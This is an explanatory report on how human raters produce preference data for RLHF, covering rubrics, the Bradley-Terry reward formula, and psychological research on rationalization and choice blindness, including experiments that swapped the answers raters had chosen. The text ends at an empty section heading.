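# Do human feedback raters change their criteria to fit preferences they already hold?

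## How human preferences become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. It relies on people usually being able to tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

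Raters, also called annotators or labelers, compare the answers. Most are paid workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Ordinary users also contribute when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they like better. Each recorded choice of one answer over another for the same prompt is called a preference label. Many projects also ask raters to say how strong the preference is, score each answer on separate qualities, and give their reasons in a sentence or two.

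### One comparison from start to finish

Raters begin with guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They list four criteria for judging an answer, in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting, and clarity. When two criteria favor different answers, the higher-priority one should decide. A written list like this is called a rubric. Some rubrics also give each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts, but this one gives only the order.

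AI developers differ in how much guidance they give raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describing an approach that "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful. OpenAI gave its roughly 40 contractors more specific instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the company's InstructGPT models, prints excerpts from them. The instructions define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", explain how to trade these off, and then tell raters to use their best judgment. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The researchers also amended the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure, so a rater's criteria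 can change simply because the employer changed them.

Next the rater reads the prompt and the two answers. An example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines uses the prompt "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Response 1 names solar and wind power and focuses on pollution and public health. Response 2 adds hydropower and covers greenhouse gases and future generations. Both are a few sentences long, on topic and free of obvious mistakes. Raters may search the web to check facts.

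While reading, the rater starts to lean towards one of the answers. This could happen after a careful check of all four criteria, or within a line or two. Lambert lists giving too much weight to the beginning of an answer among the known biases of preference data. The HelpSteer forms have no field for this leaning, so the data don't record when it arose or what caused it.

Raters then choose between the answers. In HelpSteer2, they could rate either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or mark the pair as having no valid answer. The scale offered no tie because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from staying neutral. Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and "much better" when one answer was correct and the other was not. Other projects allow ties.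 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want chatbots to do with remembered information, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Raters may also score the answers and give reasons for their choices, and the order of these steps varies. HelpSteer2 raters could already see both answers when they scored each one on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they chose between them only after scoring. InstructGPT raters gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice, before ranking all the outputs for that prompt. HelpSteer3 raters wrote a justification, which is the reason for a preference label, in 10 to 50 words. In the guidelines' sample justification for the renewable-energy pair, the reason for preferring Response 1 is its "additional information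 about transition to renewable sources".

The HelpSteer2 form had raters enter scores before recording a choice, but this order doesn't prove that the scores led to the choice. A rater who leaned towards Response 1 while reading could carry that leaning into all five scores. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in two answers' helpfulness scores and the recorded preference. This would be expected if the scores guided the choice, but also if a single impression produced both. Even when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

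A single rater's verdict rarely goes straight into training. Three to five raters independently judged most HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers kept the three verdicts closest to one another, averaged them, and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. Agreement among the raw preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Filtering raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.878. The last figure therefore overstates how much the raters originally agreed. All three figures measure agreement on verdicts, and raters who prefer the same response may do so for different reasons.

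### Which records reach the reward model

According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, whatever else the rater supplied. For example, InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. The developers broke each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, and dropped any ties. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model's training objective contains only these comparisons, not the 1-to-7 marks or the yes-or-no answers.

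The role of preference strength is less settled. Meta used it in *Llama 2* (2023), where training required a wider gap between the two answers' scores for a "significantly better" label than for a "slightly better" one. Meta dropped this term for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the gains had shrunk at larger scale. Wang and colleagues had more success by giving strong preferences more weight in training. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, compared with 91.5 for the same method without strength. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used strength as a filter, testing its models only on pairs where raters had called one answer "much better", because slight preferences turned out to be unreliable.

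Developers usually keep separate scores "on the side" (Lambert, *Lecture 8*) for checks and analysis. But they can also use them to train a reward model that predicts the scores. Wang and colleagues trained one on the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores alone, and it reached 93.0, about the same as training on comparisons. Further training that model on comparisons raised the result to 93.7, so the two kinds of record seem to carry somewhat different information.

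Justifications mostly help researchers interpret the data. The HelpSteer2 team trained a model to write out the human reasons and then name the better response, and it scored 88.1. The same kind of model trained to output only "Response 1" or "Response 2" scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations, but they caution that the data covered only about 6,600 tasks and that raters wrote in free form. In the usual pipeline, the reward model is trained on raters' labels, including any chosen for bad reasons, but not on their justifications, so an invented justification would do little direct harm.

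With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the same preference pairs, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains. For tasks involving images, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes asking raters for optional corrections to the answer they had chosen, since they had only judged it better than the alternative shown and it could still contain errors.

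### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%.

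Training compares these predictions with the labels. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers the scores of rejected ones. The calculation doesn't use the rubric, so accuracy and clarity affect the scores only to the extent that the raters, taken together, favor accurate or clear answers.

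Raters who compared computer code for the HelpSteer3 dataset had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those comparisons did badly on coding questions where only correctness counts. It scored 54.8% on one benchmark, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on all the English-language data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style criteria may partly explain the poor results, though the benchmarks also used a different kind of programming problem.

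The formula allows for noise, since a rater may sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, but it assumes that the underlying preference stays fixed. Each answer to a prompt has one score, and the odds of a rater picking one answer over another depend only on the gap between their scores, not on who is judging, how many pairs that person has already seen, or which criterion they have in mind. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls this an idealized setting and examines how closely real raters match it. Lambert says more bluntly that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one number.

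When raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 comparisons a second time, they favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where the first preference had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". Repeat judgments alone cannot distinguish a changed preference from a stable but noisy one. For example, a rater with a constant 80% chance of choosing answer A would also choose the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

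### Human preference data in 2026

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. For other tasks, they often use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparison instead of a person. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI data is consistent but prone to systematic bias.

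Rubric scoring developed alongside this from late 2024. A language model writes a list of criteria for one prompt, a language model checks answers against the list, and the result serves as the reward. One published rubric, for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, has ten items, the first of which is whether the response contains exactly five artefacts. The criteria exist before any answer is scored. Human raters may also have a rubric in advance, but showing whether it determines their choices takes separate evidence.

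People are still part of the process. Lambert, writing in late November 2026, reports that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to AI. The balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not known outside the companies that build them.

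Their collection methods are nearly as obscure. Lambert notes that no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication by default, and laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI once published the full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Detailed knowledge of the rater's task therefore comes largely from NVIDIA's datasets and one OpenAI project from 2022. A company today could ask raters its questions in a different order, or not ask for reasons at all, without outsiders being able to tell.

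The record doesn't show how a rater gets from reading the answers to choosing one. In the renewable-energy pair, the model justification credits Response 1 with additional information, but Response 2 has some too, since it alone mentions hydropower. A rater who preferred Response 2 could have cited the same criterion just as truthfully. Perhaps the rater compared the answers on information and chose the one that seemed to have more. Or perhaps the rater first liked one answer for its tone or opening line, and then settled on information as a respectable reason, which is roughly what psychologists mean by rationalization. Either process can leave the same label, scores and explanation, so the record alone can't show whether the rater used the criterion to choose or adopted it afterward.

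## What counts as shifting criteria after the fact

To show that a rater bent the criteria to fit a preference, one first needs an account of what following the criteria would look like. The usual account is a weighted sum. In classical decision theory, as Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) describe it in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, people score each option on every attribute, multiply each score by the importance of the attribute, and add up the results. For two AI answers, the rater prefers A when

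w₁(a₁ - b₁) + w₂(a₂ - b₂) + ... > 0

Here a₁ and b₁ are the scores of A and B on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and so on for the other criteria. A priority order like the one in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is an extreme case, in which the top criterion weighs so much that the others matter only when A and B tie on it.

Suppose a user asks how to clean mould off bathroom tiles. Answer A is easy to follow but has a detail wrong, so the rater gives it 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. Answer B is more accurate but harder to read, so it gets 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. The rater has said that accuracy counts for 0.7 and clarity for 0.3. A's total is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, and B's is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. B is better by the rater's own criteria, but the rater picks A.

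### Four ways to account for the choice

The mismatch could be a slip, such as a click on the wrong button. If it isn't, the rater may leave the scores and weights alone and give a reason that played no part in the choice. Perhaps A's friendly opening won the rater over, but the justification mentions its practical tips. The tips may well be there. The reason is still invented, because the rater would have picked A without them. (Choice blindness experiments draw out such reasons by getting people to defend choices they never made.)

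In reweighting, the rater instead restates the weights, here as 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for clarity, so that A wins by 7.8 to 6.8 and the criteria now agree with the choice. A smaller change would also work, because A trails by 2 points on accuracy and leads by 3 on clarity, so it wins whenever the weight on accuracy is below 0.6. Moving that weight from 0.7 to 0.55 would reverse the verdict, though the rater would hardly seem to have changed standards. Hiring experiments test for this pattern in evaluators who already have a favourite candidate.

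The rater could also keep the weights and raise A's accuracy score from 6 to 8, which makes A the winner by 8.3 to 7.4. Even a 7 would have been enough. The change is a halo effect if the rater raised the score because of a general liking for A, but a correction if the rater looked up the doubtful detail and found that A had it right.

Finally, the rater may notice that only A warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, and that the rubric has no criterion for safety. Suppose the rater adds one, scores A 9 and B 5 on it, and sets the weights at 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for clarity and 0.3 for safety. A then wins by 7.5 to 6.7. This is refinement if the rater then applies the safety criterion to every pair, including pairs where the answer they like more lacks a warning.

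Strictly speaking, only a change in the criteria or their weights is a criteria shift. A rater can invent a reason without changing the criteria they use, and a halo effect changes the scores without changing the criteria. A criteria shift is rationalization when the rater's leaning caused it. For example, a rater who leaned towards response A would have kept the old weights, or moved them the other way, if they had leaned towards B. This is hard to check because it depends on what the rater would have done with a different leaning. The HelpSteer2 form also has no field for weights, so a researcher would have to infer them from how scores relate to choices over many pairs.

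### Three meanings of "after"

"After the fact" can mean after seeing the answers, after starting to lean towards one of them, or after recording the choice. A rater who has only seen the answers may not prefer either yet, but the bleach warning could still change their criteria just by drawing attention to safety. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes people make to their criteria while grading outputs, whether or not a preference causes them.

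Many psychologists used to think that people changed how they judged their options only after choosing. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people who commit to one option feel uncomfortable about the good points of the one they gave up, and they relieve the discomfort by thinking better of the one they chose. On this view, someone who is only leaning toward an option has not yet made a choice to justify.

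Simon and colleagues tested the timing of such shifts with imaginary job offers. Eighty undergraduates first rated features such as salary and commute for desirability and importance. They then read two offers, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with better pay and more vacation. The researchers told them to put off deciding because a buyout might eliminate one of the jobs. The students then rated the features again, and the researchers asked which job they were leaning towards only after this second rating.

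Students who chose the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings in its favour before the final decision. Their score on an index combining desirability and importance, where lower numbers favour that job, went from -0.11 to -0.23 at the leaning stage and to -0.27 after the decision. Among students who chose the other job, the index barely moved at the leaning stage, from 0.07 to 0.08, and ended at 0.11. The evidence for an early shift therefore comes from one of the two groups.

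Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, found that people's ratings of snacks shifted before they reported a choice. Participants rated snacks one at a time and later saw them in pairs. Some had to rate both snacks in a pair again before reporting which they preferred. These new ratings were further apart than the original ones, and part of the extra gap disappeared soon afterwards. Lee and Holyoak think that people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each snack, and that working it out more precisely when comparing two helps them decide. Larger gaps went with faster, more confident and more consistent choices, but we would also expect speed and confidence if people were talking themselves into a choice.

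### The mirrored-pair test

Rationalization and refinement can lead to the same new weights for a single pair, so researchers need a second pair to tell them apart. Suppose the rater who moved to 0.4 and 0.6 had liked A for its friendly tone. Researchers could write two more answers to the same prompt with the scores swapped, so that the friendly answer gets 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, and the plain one gets 6 and 9.

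A rater who has really come to value clarity more will keep the new weights and pick the plain answer, which wins by 7.8 to 6.8. A rationalizing rater will stay with the friendly answer and decide that accuracy matters after all. With the weight on accuracy back at 0.7, the friendly answer wins by 7.4 to 6.9.

This test works only if the rater is drawn to an answer by something outside the rubric that researchers can carry over to the mirrored pair, such as tone. It also needs many raters, because one rater's weights may vary by chance. And it can miss some rationalization. A rater who remembers putting clarity first may do so again to stay consistent, even if the original motive was to defend A. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the original pair to half the raters and the mirrored pair to the other half.

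*The Elasticity of Preferences* (2016) reports a similar experiment that did not involve AI answers. Participants chose between options that differed on several attributes, then did the same task again six to eight weeks later. Their preferences for the attributes shifted to support the first choice, returned nearly to where they started before the second task, and then shifted again to support the second choice, whichever option it was. If the first choice had taught people something lasting about what matters to them, their preferences should not have reverted. In a second study, the researchers manipulated how favourable the options were and saw a similar pattern.

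### Why weights can seem to follow the choice

A simpler check would be to ask raters how much weight they give each criterion before and after a comparison, and see whether the weights shift to favour the response they chose. But the weights can shift this way even when no rater has changed their mind.

Suppose 100 raters all say beforehand that they give accuracy a weight of 0.7. People can't report such a number exactly, and half of them really use 0.55 while the other half use 0.85. The raters at 0.55 pick A, because they are below the tipping point of 0.6, and the raters at 0.85 pick B. When researchers ask for the weights again, the answers are still imprecise, but they average out to each group's true weight. The average therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.55 among those who picked A and rises from 0.7 to 0.85 among those who picked B. Both groups seem to have changed their criteria to suit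 their choice, although they chose according to criteria they already had.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, made this argument against the free-choice experiment, which psychologists had used since 1956 to show that choosing changes what people like. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down, which psychologists call spreading.

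Chen and Risen assume that ratings and choices both at least partly reflect people's preferences, and that ratings also contain some error. Suppose people first rate item X above item Y by D points. If their preferences don't change, Chen and Risen reason, the gap should still average D when they rate the items again. But people who choose X probably like it more, relative to Y, than people who choose Y do. The second gap should therefore average more than D among people who chose X and less than D among people who chose Y, so the ratings in both groups move towards the choice even though preferences haven't changed.

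To test this, Chen and Risen changed the order of the steps. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, and the other half after the second. When the choice came between the rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. When it came at the end, the prints that students would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, before the students knew a choice was coming. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

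A second experiment, with 100 students, made the choice matter more by promising them the print they picked. Average spreading was 1.94 places in the group that had already chosen and 0.94 in the group that had not, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Across the two experiments, the groups that had not yet chosen showed about half to four fifths as much spreading as the groups that had.

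Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the free-choice design always produces spreading under their assumptions. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that this is not always true. The second gap need not average D. In their counterexample, someone might first rate two items 0 and 2 when the true gap can only be 1 or 2. The first ratings then tend to exaggerate the gap, so the second ratings tend to be closer together. Since most people choose the item they rated higher, this looks like a shift away from the choice. The theorem does hold when the first two ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi think decades of consistent spreading still count as evidence, but they agree that the design is flawed because it can show a change in people whose preferences are fixed.

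In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) illustrated the flaw by simulating people whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart when the two had equal first ratings, but hardly at all when one item was attractive and the other wasn't. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since a hard choice leaves more to justify. So even if the weights raters give their criteria changed most on the closest pairs, this would not prove rationalization.

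### What random assignment adds

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomizing which answer each rater comes to favour. With the 100 raters, they could toss a coin for each person to choose whether A or B gets the friendly opening. Both groups would then have roughly the same mix of people at 0.55 and 0.85, and would make the same kinds of error in reporting their weights. Without rationalization, both groups should average about 0.7 when asked again. If the raters nudged towards A averaged 0.62 and those nudged towards B averaged 0.78, and the gap was too large to be due to chance, the nudge must have caused it.

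The comparison has to include raters who resisted the nudge, because if people are grouped by what they chose, the groups may have had different criteria from the start. In another version of their job-offer experiment, Simon and colleagues randomly assigned which job had the more pleasant location. Most students followed this nudge and chose the job with the better location (92% when it was the first job, 72% when it was the second). Afterwards, their importance ratings for commute, office and vacation had diverged in line with their choices. But the researchers grouped the students by the job they chose rather than the location they were assigned, so some of the divergence could reflect what the students had valued all along.

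The nudge also mustn't give raters a good reason to change their judgment. For example, labeling A as written by an expert would give them a fair reason to trust its accuracy.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) came close to random assignment by secretly swapping some of the photographs that people had chosen. Later ratings still moved towards the face people believed they had picked. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw in various ways, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), so choosing does seem to change preferences by a moderate amount. However, these studies were not about AI answers, and a change in how much people like an option is different from a change in how much weight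 they give a criterion.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large experiment on decisions under risk, in which the researchers effectively randomized choices that carried no information about what people preferred. Choosing an option did not make people more likely to choose it later. Perhaps the thinking that goes into a choice normally changes preferences more than the choice itself does. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021), people's ratings of snacks shifted in the same general way when they did other tasks instead of choosing, such as judging how similar two snacks were. If that explanation is right, raters could be prone to such shifts before they record anything, since most of their job is close comparison.

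## Reasons given for choices that were never made

A rater's justification can be false even when nothing in the data shows it. Psychologists therefore look for situations where they know in advance that a stated reason can't be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977) describes one that they found by accident. They were running what looked like a consumer survey and had tried and failed to sway people by changing the smell of the clothes. In one version, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

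When the interviewers asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and virtually everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a choice by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

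In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt particular answers later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide", which may well have been true but can't explain the increase.

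People also blamed things that had made no difference. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall rated the film no lower than students who watched it without the noise, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

These results don't show how often people get their reasons wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked tasks on which they expected people to fail. However, they were about as bad at predicting what would influence participants as the participants were at reporting it. The stockings result can also be read more charitably. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off choosing the goods they see first, on the left, in favour of those they see later. Someone who did this could truthfully report having compared the stockings and found the last pair best, without knowing that the order had influenced the comparison.

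*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of how researchers have used the stockings study, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and then fault introspection for missing the causes. This may be a fair defence of introspection, but it is little help to a developer who reads "clearer explanation" in a rater's justification and wants to know whether the rater chose the label for that reason.

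### Swapped photographs

Researchers can detect a position effect only by comparing many people, since any one shopper might have picked the right-most stockings anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get evidence about individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter hid a second card, showing the opposite face, behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs down and slid over what looked like the chosen one but was actually the face the participant had rejected. The participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

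Two people saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Counting swaps that people picked out later, even alongside wrong guesses, raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants caught more swaps when they had unlimited time for each choice, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a swap.

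Some explanations could only be about the swapped-in face, such as praise for the woman's dark hair from a participant who had chosen a blonde. Others could only be about the face the participant had chosen, such as praise for her smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Some were too general to be about either face in particular. Judges who didn't know which trials were swaps found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and certain as the explanations of real ones.

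Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, searched more thoroughly for differences between explanations of real and false choices. The 80 participants caught 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of false choices with 228 of real ones, first by counting kinds of words and then with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that maps texts by which words tend to occur together. In one condition, they encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute, hoping that longer explanations would be easier to tell apart. Those explanations averaged 97 words, compared with 20 in the other condition. The researchers still found very few differences.

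So a developer can't expect to recognize an invented justification by its tone or lack of detail. HelpSteer3's ten-word minimum may weed out empty answers, but people can easily write ten specific words about a choice they didn't make. The 2005 paper suggests that ordinary explanations may also be mostly invented, since they look the same as the ones given for choices people didn't make, but the data don't require that conclusion. People may draw on a common stock of reasons, such as eyes and smiles, whether or not those reasons are true, and comparing the wording wouldn't show which ones are.

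Researchers have since found choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea and opinions on moral questions, but its strength varies widely. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct caught almost all of them (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*). A rater comparing AI answers usually reads two unfamiliar texts written for someone else's prompt, which is more like choosing between strangers' faces than between familiar brands of chocolate.

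### Swapped AI answers

An experiment in March 2026 repeated the photograph trick with AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. For each pair, raters read a conversation with the two possible answers side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. On ten of the 20 trials, a new page then showed a single answer and asked the rater to justify the choice in writing. On four of those ten, the page showed the answer the rater had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

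That made 200 swaps. Raters objected to 18 of them (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. Each justification was sorted into one of four categories, according to which answer its content matched.

| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the answer shown was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Gave reasons that matched the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
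| Gave reasons that matched the answer shown | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The clearest invented reasons are the 42 justifications that matched the answer shown. The rater who praised "a clear list of steps" had chosen an answer without one, so the list can't have been the reason for the choice. This rater invented a reason based on a sensible criterion, but did not necessarily change criteria.

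The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest the opposite. These raters seem to have remembered what they liked and written about that, perhaps barely looking at the answer on the page, so their reasons may have been honest. The 71 vague justifications prove little, since "Good response. I like it" would suit almost any answer. The experiment therefore found demonstrably false reasons in about a fifth of the swaps, not in 91% of them.

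### What the raters may have noticed

The page made the swap hard to catch by showing only one answer, without the other for comparison or the letter A or B that might have helped the rater remember their choice. The answers were short, between 50 and 500 characters, and the experimenter had excluded only nearly identical pairs, so some pairs may have shared much of their wording. Many were probably also close calls, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's original annotators only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

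The rule for counting detections was also strict. A rater had to say that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, and criticizing the answer didn't count. In their own experiments, Grassi and colleagues also counted an explanation as a detection if it clearly referred to the original choice. If all 69 justifications that matched the original choice met that standard, the detection rate would rise from 9% to 43.5%. Only 22% of the raters ever objected to a swap, but 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

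Grassi and colleagues directly tested whether people notice swaps but don't report them. In their first experiment, 41 people made 30 choices between colour photographs on a computer. After eight of these choices, the computer showed them the wrong picture. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. The researchers then revealed the trick and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, and participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported.

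A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave a much lower figure of 29%. Those participants also wrongly picked out about 9% of the pairs that hadn't been swapped, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses. Grassi and colleagues pooled the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In both experiments, the pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not the participant said anything. With faces, this happened even after swaps that participants neither reported nor picked out later. Participants may have noticed those swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they were never aware of.

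In 2013, Johansson and colleagues cited unpublished data in which participants' pupils did not react to unnoticed swaps. According to Grassi and colleagues, Johansson's group reported a reaction in a 2023 paper but interpreted it as a sign of mental effort rather than awareness.

People had ordinary reasons for not reporting a swap. Of the ten participants in the photograph experiment who never did, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others assumed that they had pressed the wrong key. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) also found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*).

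The raters on Prolific had no experimenter in the room to offend. But the website stated as fact what they had selected, and only workers whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work could take part. Workers may avoid disputing such a statement to protect their approval rate.

All this weakens the claim that raters don't know what they chose, but it does much less to restore trust in what they write. A rater who knowingly defends a choice they didn't make leaves the same false justification in the data as one who is fooled. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the pictures on the screen, even though they had noticed these weren't the ones they had picked.

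The first of two technical doubts about the experiment with AI answers is that language models did most of the coding. Two models sorted the swaps into detected and undetected and agreed on every one, which is unsurprising, since they only had to look for an explicit objection. Matching a justification to one of two answers takes more judgment. Four models did this first, and a manual check of every case then changed three. Three more models audited the justifications classified as matching the answer shown, and this audit changed another 13. The 21% is therefore less certain than the 9%.

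The other doubt is that the 200 swaps came from only 50 people, and the 18 objections from 11 of them. The published margin of error for undetected swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, matches a calculation that treats all 200 as independent. Allowing for several objections coming from the same rater would widen it by a quarter to a half. The true rate could then be as low as about 85%, which would still mean that raters missed most swaps. A more serious limit is that all 50 were online workers on a single website, and professional annotators who keep both answers on screen might notice more swaps.

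### Why labels fare better than justifications

In each of the 200 swapped trials, the rater saw both answers and gave an ordinary preference label before the swap. A normal pipeline also records the label before the reason, but without a swap. So the experiment shows that people can write reasons for a choice they didn't make. This makes it more plausible that they also invent reasons for choices they did make, but doesn't demonstrate it. Inventing a reason afterwards also doesn't change the label.

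The result might still be indirect evidence about labels. If a rater accepts the rejected answer as their own within a second or so of clicking, perhaps the preference was never strong. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had felt confident about the choice. But poor memory would have the same effect as a weak preference. A rater could check two answers carefully, pick the more accurate one, and then forget which it was when a single answer appears on a new page, particularly after a dozen similar pairs.

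The March 2026 paper concludes that how developers ask for preferences shapes the signal that enters RLHF, and that people can't detect this through introspection. The human experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion for labels. The paper also reports what happens to reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels, but those tests can't show that raters produce such labels.

Invented justifications do more direct damage when someone relies on them. A model trained to write out human reasons, like the one the HelpSteer2 team built, would learn from the invented reasons too. An auditor might read "a clear list of steps", conclude that the rater had applied the clarity criterion, and approve the work, even if the rater had chosen based on tone.

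### When a false choice changes later ones

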